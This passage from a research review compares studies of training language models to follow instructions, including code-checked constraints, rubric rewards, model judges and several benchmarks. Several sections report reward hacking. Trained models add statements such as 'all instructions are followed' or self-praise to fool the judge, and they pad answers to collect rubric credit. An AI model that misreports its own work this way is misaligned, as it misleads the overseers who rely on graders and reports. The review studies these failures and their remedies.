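The evidence so far counts fairly strongly against the idea that obedience to checkable constraints carries over to everything else, but Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Precision over Diversity*. They report that models trained only on hard constraints consistently outperform models trained on a mix of hard and soft ones, even on tests that include soft constraints. They argue that an accurate reward teaches a general skill of following instructions.

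They used VerInstruct, a dataset of about 22,000 prompts that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built for *VERIF*, a method that combines code checks with a model judge. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on its hard constraints, its soft constraints or both. Code graded the hard constraints and a model, Qwen3-32B, judged the soft ones. A response earned a reward only if it met every constraint. Their results on CFBench, a test that mixes both kinds of constraint, were:

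| Model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 22 | 22 | 25 |

Hard-only training ties with mixed training twice here and loses twice. On the average of all five tests in the study, hard-only training leads for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and mixed training leads for the other two models. That average is also biased toward hard-only training, because three of the five tests contain only hard constraints. The results therefore don't show that hard-only training consistently beats mixed training. It is more defensible to say that it does about as well.

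It beats soft-only training on average for all four models. On CFBench, which has 1,000 prompts, the lead is between zero and two points, or at most 20 prompts. The results include no margins of error, so gaps that small could be luck.

A larger problem is that CFBench and FollowBench, the other test that Zeng and colleagues use for soft constraints, both mix hard and soft constraints. Their scores count a response as a success only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. If each prompt has one hard and one soft constraint, and a model meets the soft ones 80% of the time, then raising its success on the hard ones from 70% to 80% raises its overall score from 56% to 64% with no improvement on soft constraints. Gains on a mixed test could therefore come from hard constraints alone, so they aren't evidence of transfer to soft ones.

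The comparison with the untrained models is more informative. Hard-only training raised every model's CFBench score by two to five points and also raised every FollowBench score. If it had seriously displaced soft constraints, the scores would probably have fallen. At worst, these results fit the mildest hypothesis, that the models get less practice with soft constraints. They are also consistent with the two skills reinforcing each other.

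Yoon and colleagues' tests separate the kinds of constraint better. They ran their five models on three benchmarks whose criteria go well beyond what code can check, and counted how often training improved on the starting model. Training with only the code-checked reward did so in just 14 of 45 comparisons, while training with the additional reward did so in 40.

One of the benchmarks, ComplexBench, reports results by type of constraint. Its format category is the closest to what the models had practised:

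| ComplexBench category | Qwen3-1.7B before | After code-only training | Same model with reasoning, before | After code-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 50.7 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Lexical | 57.5 | 49.7 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Semantic | 53.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| Utility | 51.1 | 40.9 | 54.9 | 50.9 |

With reasoning, the model improved on format and got worse on everything else, which is close to what displacement predicts. Without reasoning, it didn't improve even on format. These are very small models, and the losses were smaller when the model reasoned first.

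### How accurate the judge was

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weaker soft-only results to a poor judge, and they have good evidence. Three experts labelled responses to 200 prompts, half with hard constraints and half with soft ones. The table gives each grader's precision, which the paper treats as the grader's rate of agreement with the experts, and the share of failing responses it caught.

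| Grader | Constraints | Precision | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Hard | 96.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, all constraints at once | Soft | 74.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | Soft | 83.5% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all constraints at once | Soft | 86.3% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one constraint at a time | Soft | 88.7% | 74.5% |

Qwen3-32B passed almost four out of five failing responses when it judged all the constraints together. The results of soft-only training with that judge therefore show how much a model learns from a lenient grader, but little about soft constraints themselves. A stronger judge, or the same judge checking one constraint at a time, might have changed the ranking.

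The soft-only model earned rewards about 4% higher during training than the hard-only model, yet scored about two points lower on the tests. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that it was exploiting the judge, which would be surface compliance, but the evidence is weak. The two models were trained to meet different constraints under different graders, so their rewards aren't on the same scale. The soft-only models also improved on most of the tests, and fooling the judge, Qwen3-32B, would not by itself have produced those gains. Establishing surface compliance would require careful human grades for the same responses that the judge scored, early and late in training.

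In another experiment, they deliberately made the code grader unreliable by giving some responses full reward regardless of quality. This did no harm when the chance of it was 10% or less, but the harm grew at higher rates. These errors were random, however, and consistent errors are a bigger threat to the simplicity defence.

The method Zeng and colleagues recommend also uses both hard and soft constraints. It first drops prompts for which the model never earned a reward in a trial run, then limits each remaining prompt to one soft constraint, which the judge still grades. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 57 on CFBench, compared with 49 when trained on hard constraints alone. Most of the average gain came from dropping prompts. The score on a small test of writing quality also rose, from 5.9 to 6.0, so this method doesn't appear to make writing worse.

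They contrast this with a 76.8-point drop in mathematics that they attribute to Pyatkin and colleagues' method. The comparison is unfair because it sets the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B against a model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained directly from the base model. The Tulu model, which was instruction-tuned first, lost about one point on the same test.

### The attention evidence

To explain why narrow training might generalise, Zeng and colleagues examined attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes the next token. They divided each prompt into the basic request and the constraints. On IFEval, the hard-only model put more weight on the request than the starting model had (up 0.38 on the paper's scale) and less on the constraints (down 0.46). The soft-only model moved the other way by similar amounts. Zeng and colleagues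 infer that the hard-only model had learned to follow constraints so thoroughly that it needed to attend to them less, leaving more attention for the request.

If this account were right, hard constraints would help with the part of the request that nobody grades. But attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network does with information. A model may attend less to a constraint because it complies effortlessly, or for some other reason, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the skill they describe. The account also fits badly with the models that Yoon and colleagues and Pyatkin and colleagues trained, which satisfied the constraints but neglected the request. Measuring attention in those models would be a good test of the account.

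### Why *VERIF* points the other way

Peng and colleagues ran what looks like the same experiment on the same dataset and found that hard constraints alone worked badly. They started from a Tulu 3 model that had received only imitation training and removed parts of the reward one at a time. Multi-IF, in the table, tests hard constraints over several conversation turns.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
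|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

Without the judge, the CFBench score was 59 instead of 72. The starting model scored 63, so nine of those 13 points are improvement that the code-only model missed, as expected from less practice. The other four are a drop below the starting score, which fits displacement, although a drop of that size in one run is weak evidence. The code-only model improved on both tests of hard constraints, but by less than the model trained without checks on hard constraints. Learning to satisfy a judge on soft constraints seems to have helped with hard constraints more than learning hard constraints helped with soft ones.

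The full reward also raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, while the score of a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. Peng and colleagues don't give AlpacaEval scores for code-only training, so their study can't confirm the large loss that Pyatkin and colleagues found.

The CFBench scores in the two studies are almost certainly on different scales. Peng and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a score of 74, while Zeng and colleagues give it 44, and both label the measure as the share of prompts with every constraint met. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports all three of the benchmark's measures for that model: 72 for the share of individual constraints met, 38 for the share of prompts with every constraint met, and 48 for a measure that prioritizes the most important constraints. The 74 looks like the share of individual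 constraints. When Ren, He and colleagues re-tested Peng and colleagues' model in *Instructions are all you need* (2025), it scored 41 instead of 72. Readers can therefore compare the directions of the 13-point drop in one study and the two-point lead in the other, but not their sizes.

Even so, code-only training lowered the score in one study and raised it in the other. The starting models may partly explain the difference. Peng and colleagues' model had been trained only by imitation, whereas Zeng and colleagues used instruction-tuned models from Alibaba and Meta, whose existing behavior was probably harder to disrupt. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B started with a very low score and still gained five points from hard constraints.

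It may matter more that Peng and colleagues' code-only run left the soft constraints in the prompts without grading them. VerInstruct's prompts contain 6.2 constraints on average. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) sampled about 5,000 of these prompts and extracted an average of 1.78 code-checkable constraints from each, so a typical prompt has both hard and soft constraints. If a prompt asked for a polite letter under 150 words, a rude letter of 140 words got full reward, so the model had thousands of chances to learn that it could ignore a stated requirement.

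Zeng and colleagues describe the hard-only data as the 22.3% of *prompts* that have hard constraints, whereas Peng and colleagues give 22.3% as the share of *constraints* that are hard. If Zeng and colleagues separated the constraints so that their hard-only prompts asked for nothing else, the model never practised ignoring soft constraints and would have had less reason to get worse at following them. Their description is unclear on this point, but such a separation would reconcile the two results. Leaving soft constraints out of training would deprive the model of practice, while including them in prompts without grading them would train it to neglect them.

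The judges differed too. Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B, which caught 33% of failures on soft constraints in Zeng and colleagues' test, compared with 21% for Qwen3-32B. A better judge makes the combined reward look better relative to hard-only training. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.9, but the CFBench score fell by only a point.

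Neither study reproduced anything like the flower-shop answer, possibly because of how Peng and colleagues wrote VerInstruct's constraints. They started with an existing request and a good answer to it, had a model list constraints that the answer already met, and set length limits from the answer's actual length. Each prompt therefore has at least one good answer that passes every check, and getting better at the constraints mostly goes together with getting better at the request. Pyatkin and colleagues attached constraints at random and ruled out only those that contradicted each other, which is how "shoulder" ended up in a question about flower prices. Constraints chosen this way often conflict with the request, and displacement should be worst where they do. Researchers could check this by training the same model on each dataset, with code as the only grader, and comparing the AlpacaEval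 scores.

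## Training experiments with rubrics and model judges

An obvious response to these results is to grade the vague part of the instruction too. Code can't check whether a letter is likely to get a boiler fixed, but a developer can list what a good letter would do and have a model judge check each item. Researchers call this list a rubric. Each prompt has its own rubric, and each criterion in it has a weight.

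### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula. Criteria with positive weights describe things the response should do, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. For each criterion, the judge returns g = 1 if the description fits the response and g = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

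(sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

so it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter that will get the boiler fixed this week, and the model writes a short letter and a long one:

| Criterion | Weight | Short letter | Long letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the fault | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for a repair by a given date | 5 | Yes | Yes |
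| Is polite | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the landlord's duty to make repairs | 2 | No | Yes |
| Makes a false legal claim | −3 | No | Yes |

The short letter earns 10 points for what it includes and 3 for avoiding the false claim, so its reward is 13/15, or about 0.87. The long letter earns 12/15, or 0.80, so training favours the short one.

That result depends on the judge noticing the false claim. If the judge misses it, the long letter gets a perfect score. The long letter also gets a perfect score if the rubric omits the last criterion, while the short one gets 10/12. Training favours the worse letter in both cases, but a better judge would fix only the first. Even a rubric that looks complete is only somebody's best guess at what makes such a letter work.

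### Gains from checklists and rubrics

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a separate checklist for each instruction and used them to decide which responses a model should learn to prefer. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. One advantage of checklists is that people can read and dispute them, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only an overall score.

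*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric-based training method developed at Meta and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model. It also introduces a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, for which human experts wrote the prompts and rubrics. A response passes only if OpenAI's o3-mini judges that it meets every criterion. Training raised Maverick's pass rate from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its score on MultiChallenge, another test of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3, and its IFEval score stayed at about 90.

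Much of the work went into training the judge, Maverick. Before this training, it agreed poorly with human experts about which criteria a response met, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.515. First, He and colleagues trained it to imitate the experts' written evaluations, which raised the score to 0.656. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the experts' verdicts, bringing the score to 0.728, about level with o3-mini.

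A response earned a reward only when it met every criterion. With partial credit instead, the average pass rate was 53.6%. On single prompts with many instructions, the model trained with partial credit passed 49.8% of the time, down from 60.7% before any training. This drop would be expected if the model had learned to give up one criterion to meet others, but it was better than the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward at remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation. The benchmark also counts only complete successes, which favors a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

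These are real gains on soft constraints such as tone. But He and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and wanted criteria that a judge could easily verify one at a time. Their results therefore show that rubrics can help a model follow many stated instructions at once, but provide little evidence about vague ones.

### Responses that claim success

Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found that the model had started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. When a user asked for jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, the model followed each joke with a note about the requirements it met, then revised and reprinted the whole set. When asked for a party invitation with five exclamation points, a model trained with the untuned judge counted its exclamation points and repeatedly rewrote the invitation.

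He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, requiring the response to be complete and free of oddities such as long self-evaluations. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples rather than a measured rate.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how common the trick can become. They first trained a small open model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric. They then trained the small model on a rubric reward, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps of rubric-reward training, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers to science questions. When the same judge regraded those answers with an instruction not to credit such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

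One of the questions asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model described its own response as factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, added that it met the rubric criteria, and received a perfect score. A competing model that set out the mathematics scored 0.648. Self-praise satisfied the judge here, much as repeated keywords satisfied the code that graded the flower-shop answer.

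In its first stage, the competing model instead wrote its own answers and learned to match the next-token probabilities of the larger model, which could see the rubric. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. Both models had the same reward in the second stage, so the habits a model has before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal when a judge is easy to fool.

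### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated judge errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each subject. The four main runs were otherwise identical. They lacked the resources to repeat any of them, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

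To check the training judge, the researchers had three frontier models from different companies grade the same responses against the same rubrics. They then calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, was rejected by all three models. For example, if the judge newly credited criteria worth 100 points and all three models rejected criteria worth 39 of those points, the share would be 39%.

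| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credit, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credit, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Although the judge was right about 83% of the time, most of what the model was newly getting credit for by the end of the medical run was wrong, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run, but not the strong-judge runs, with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. Both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so the problem wasn't confined to the smallest model.

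The rate can overstate the damage, because it rises when genuine improvements run out, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. By the panel's grading, the weak-judge medical model rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. Its score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and ended at 0.277. The strong-judge model peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. On these measures, the second half of training with the weak judge was mostly wasted, but the model kept most of its earlier gains.

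Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or had not properly supported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something that was only on roughly the right topic. For the lease with the hidden clause, a judge might accept a list of costly clauses without the explanations the rubric required, or a general warning about fees in place of the clause itself. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

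In a test that bears directly on the decoupling argument, they showed the original model each medical question together with its rubric, so that every criterion became an explicit instruction. It scored 0.75 on the panel's grading. When it saw only the question, it scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised that above 0.38. The model could already do most of what the criteria required, but it had trouble working out from the question alone what the rubric's author would want.

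Some of those requirements would be hard for anyone to guess. Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from RubricHub. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection and reproduces the rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. The rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and at least two uses each of two names for the injury. IFEval tests the same kinds of requirement, but here the user never asked for them. A rubric meant to capture the quality of an open-ended answer can end up rewarding things that are easy to check.

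### When the rubric leaves things out

A strong judge doesn't help with a fault that the rubric never mentions. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the strong-judge medical model on 500 prompts. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

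They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This resembles the move from A to B in the three-policy example, where the graded quality improves but the user gets a worse answer. Overall quality fell about twice as much when training used the weak judge, so a better judge still helped.

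Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the response being correct or avoiding something undesirable. The model being trained improved on the first kind of criterion, from 27.6% to 42.5% success, but got slightly worse on the second, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

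The imbalance arises because whoever writes a rubric can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might ramble or mislead. Like Rufus-Air with its optional criteria, the model kept adding material. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. This seems to be mostly because they made more claims overall, since answers with higher scores on the presence criteria had more false claims but not a higher proportion of them.

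The comparison without a rubric was not fully neutral, because the instructions for the "rubric-free" graders named conciseness and relevance as qualities to rate and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible for judging medical answers, but it makes the graders more likely to mark down long, error-prone ones. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoiding faults. The average overall rating there fell by only 0.24 points.

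### Whether adding up the points is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal with Qwen3 models and offers another explanation. A weighted sum, like an average across constraints, lets easy additions make up for one serious omission. In medicine, a reminder to drink water can then add as much to the score as the decision to send someone to hospital.

The study measured this before training. It took the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one extra item, and still earn a clearly higher reward.

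Training the 4-billion-parameter model had the effect expected from these numbers. Its score for coverage, which uses criteria specific to each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for appropriateness, which uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never rewarded, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the advice to seek care.

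The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out danger and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if the response meets all of its criteria, so

group score = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

where g is 1 for a criterion met or a fault avoided. Each group also has a failure clause, for instance that the answer must not delay urgent care. The results for several versions of the reward were:

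| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

These results are averages over three runs, which makes them more reliable than most in this area. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum seems to be part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults could still account for much of the remaining loss. Even with the best version, appropriateness ended far below its starting value. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total,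 and the responses were more than three times as long as the original model's.

The same model did better on this measure when it learned to copy the answers released with the rubric data, with its appropriateness rising to 66.3. Its HealthBench score roughly matched that of the model trained with the new groups, but it lost 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical exam and 5.1 on a hard science test. The earlier drop in appropriateness came from turning the criteria into a reward and optimising it, rather than from the rubric data itself.

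### Changing the rubric during or before training

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues remove a random selection of criteria at each training step, usually 30% to 50%. They grade all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. This is meant to stop a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

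When the 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, its medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Late in training, its average medical score from the stronger judge was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria removed. In science, the average was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. Across all model sizes, dropout raised the late-training score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science.

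Some rubrics state a requirement several times, so Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight when removed independently, but half the time when removed as a block. Removing similar criteria together gave further gains of about 1 to 3 points, although nearly every setting had only one run.

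Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, but the developer needs a way to recognise the peak. A stronger judge can do that but costs more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was hidden. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

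Stopping early helps less when the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, so training would have had to stop very early to avoid the drop.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair the rubric before training starts. An attacker model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. In their example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric misses the error because it checks only the capital. If a second check confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

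The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average across nine tests, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Repairing rubrics this way is the most direct remedy for omissions, but it can add only faults that the models involved can recognise. In the main experiments, one fairly small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plays every role in the repair process. If it can't recognise that a lease clause is dangerous, it can't build an attack around that clause or confirm that a response has missed it.

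### Results outside medicine

Medicine may be an unusually bad case for rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the ordinary weighted sum in four areas and had two model judges compare the trained and original 4-billion-parameter models without a rubric:

| Area | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers original | GPT-5.6-luna prefers original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
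| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In the science row, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other almost always preferred the original, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on models for the final verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, and its members agreed with the experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. But the experts had marked answers from ordinary GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't establish how well the panel grades answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

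Both judges almost unanimously preferred the trained model in writing, the area closest to a request like "Make this letter better". This is good evidence against the idea that grading vague work with a rubric always backfires. The study does not establish why writing improved, but suggests that the model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. The judges may also both favor the style that the rubrics rewarded. Checking this would require human readers.

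Most of the other experiments use questions in medicine and science. Unlike instructions in general, these usually have a correct answer, even if grading it is hard. "My baby has a fever" is an exception, because the parent doesn't say what they want to know. A doctor would probably begin by asking how old the baby is. The rubric graded a single reply and rewarded coverage, so the model could score higher by answering every question the parent might have had than by asking one.

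## Benchmark tests of finished models

Most of the training experiments used small open models, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial one. Anyone with access can run a benchmark on a released model, so benchmarks cover more of the systems people use. But two released models usually differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the cause of a gap between their scores is rarely clear.

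### Unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated strong models from weaker ones well. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that many models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They built IFBench, the test of unfamiliar constraints used for several of the results above, from 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks. One type requires two declarative sentences for every question. Some constraints came from people who had tried them on language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached the constraints to real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts, and code grades the responses, as in IFEval.

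When IFBench launched, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on it. Overfitting to IFEval is probably part of the explanation, but Pyatkin and colleagues also chose difficult constraints. The Tulu 3 model they started from met 94% of IFEval's format constraints, but 35% of IFBench's format constraints and 7% of its constraints on words. Some IFBench prompts forbid consecutive words that start with the same letter, which would be hard even for a model that had never seen IFEval. Measuring overfitting alone would require new constraints no harder than IFEval's.

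Scores have since risen a lot. The highest on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing organization, is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3, with Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 just behind at 82.9%. But models of similar general ability can be far apart. In May 2026 Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, compared scores with the same organization's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks:

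| Model | IFBench | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | between 54.3% and 58.6% | 57 |

The table doesn't support the idea that following checkable constraints always comes at the expense of general ability, or that the two always improve together. If the first were true, GPT-5.5 and Gemini should have lower index scores than Claude, and if the second were true, Claude should do better on IFBench. The columns aren't fully independent, however, because IFBench was one of the tests in the index.

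Declan Jackson, who works at the testing organization, told Ai2 that developers concentrate on training models for coding and tool use, and that instruction-following rarely improves as a by-product. If he is right, some commercial models get too little training even on checkable constraints. The worry that such training weakens the pursuit of vague instructions depends on developers rewarding constraints heavily, which may be truer of some companies than others.

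### Small changes to the request

A model can also pass a test prompt and fail a nearly identical one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, 2025) first noticed this when they changed a word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" and Qwen3-8B failed many prompts it had passed before.

IFEval++ adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. If the original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, three variants reword it, three add a harmless extra requirement, such as plain-text paragraphs, and three slightly change the task or the constraint, for instance to "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

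GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on the groups of ten, the best result among 46 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Rewording alone lowered scores much less. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings 90.4% of the time, so most of its drop came from variants that changed what it had to do.

Some fall is inevitable when one failure in ten counts as failure. A model that passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Dong and colleagues therefore gave four open models the *same* prompt ten times, with random sampling, and counted how often every attempt passed:

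| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, ten times | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Repetition alone produced more than half of the fall for the three Qwen models and about a third for Llama. The rest is a reasonable estimate of what changing the prompt adds, though probably a low one, because the models answered the ten versions without random sampling.

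IFEval++ covers only constraints that code can check, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't grade the content of the answers. Still, if models are this sensitive to a change from 600 words to 610, a good result on one vague request is weak evidence about how they would handle a slightly different one.

Failures on checkable constraints also have an easy remedy that failures on vague ones lack. Dong and colleagues had models write several responses and used code to look for one that passed. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. A user who asks for a better letter could also get three drafts, but someone would have to judge which was best. Dong and colleagues note that extending the method to other areas may be difficult without a suitable way to select responses.

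### Constraints the answer already met

IFEval and IFBench measure whether a response meets its constraints. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured what the constraints do to the rest of the response. Their metric, SustainScore, works as follows:

1. Give the model a task, and keep the task only if the model solves it.
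2. Turn five features of the successful answer into constraints. Scripts extract a length and a keyword to include or avoid, and a language model describes the answer's method, style and structure.
3. Add these constraints to the original task.
4. Run the model again and check whether it still solves the task.

The score is the percentage of tasks the model still solves. The constraints describe an answer the model has already written, so they should avoid the flower-shop problem, in which almost no natural answer could have passed. The researchers checked 200 of the constraints by hand, and 195 matched the original answer.

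The tasks were mathematics problems, programming problems and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts:

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics kept | Multi-hop questions kept | Code kept | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
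| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude did best of the 21 models tested. GPT-4.1 mini solved as many programming problems as Claude without added constraints, and its IFEval score was nearly as high. But adding constraints made it fail about half the problems it had solved.

### How much of the loss comes from constraints

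These figures overstate the harm, because the method starts only with tasks the model has already solved. Suppose a model always solves 70 problems out of 100, never solves 10, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. It will typically solve 80 on the first attempt. If a harmless change to the prompt gives it a fresh chance at the uncertain ones, it will solve about 75 of those 80 again, for a score of 94%. It will also solve about five that it failed before, which keeps its overall accuracy the same, but SustainScore doesn't count those five.

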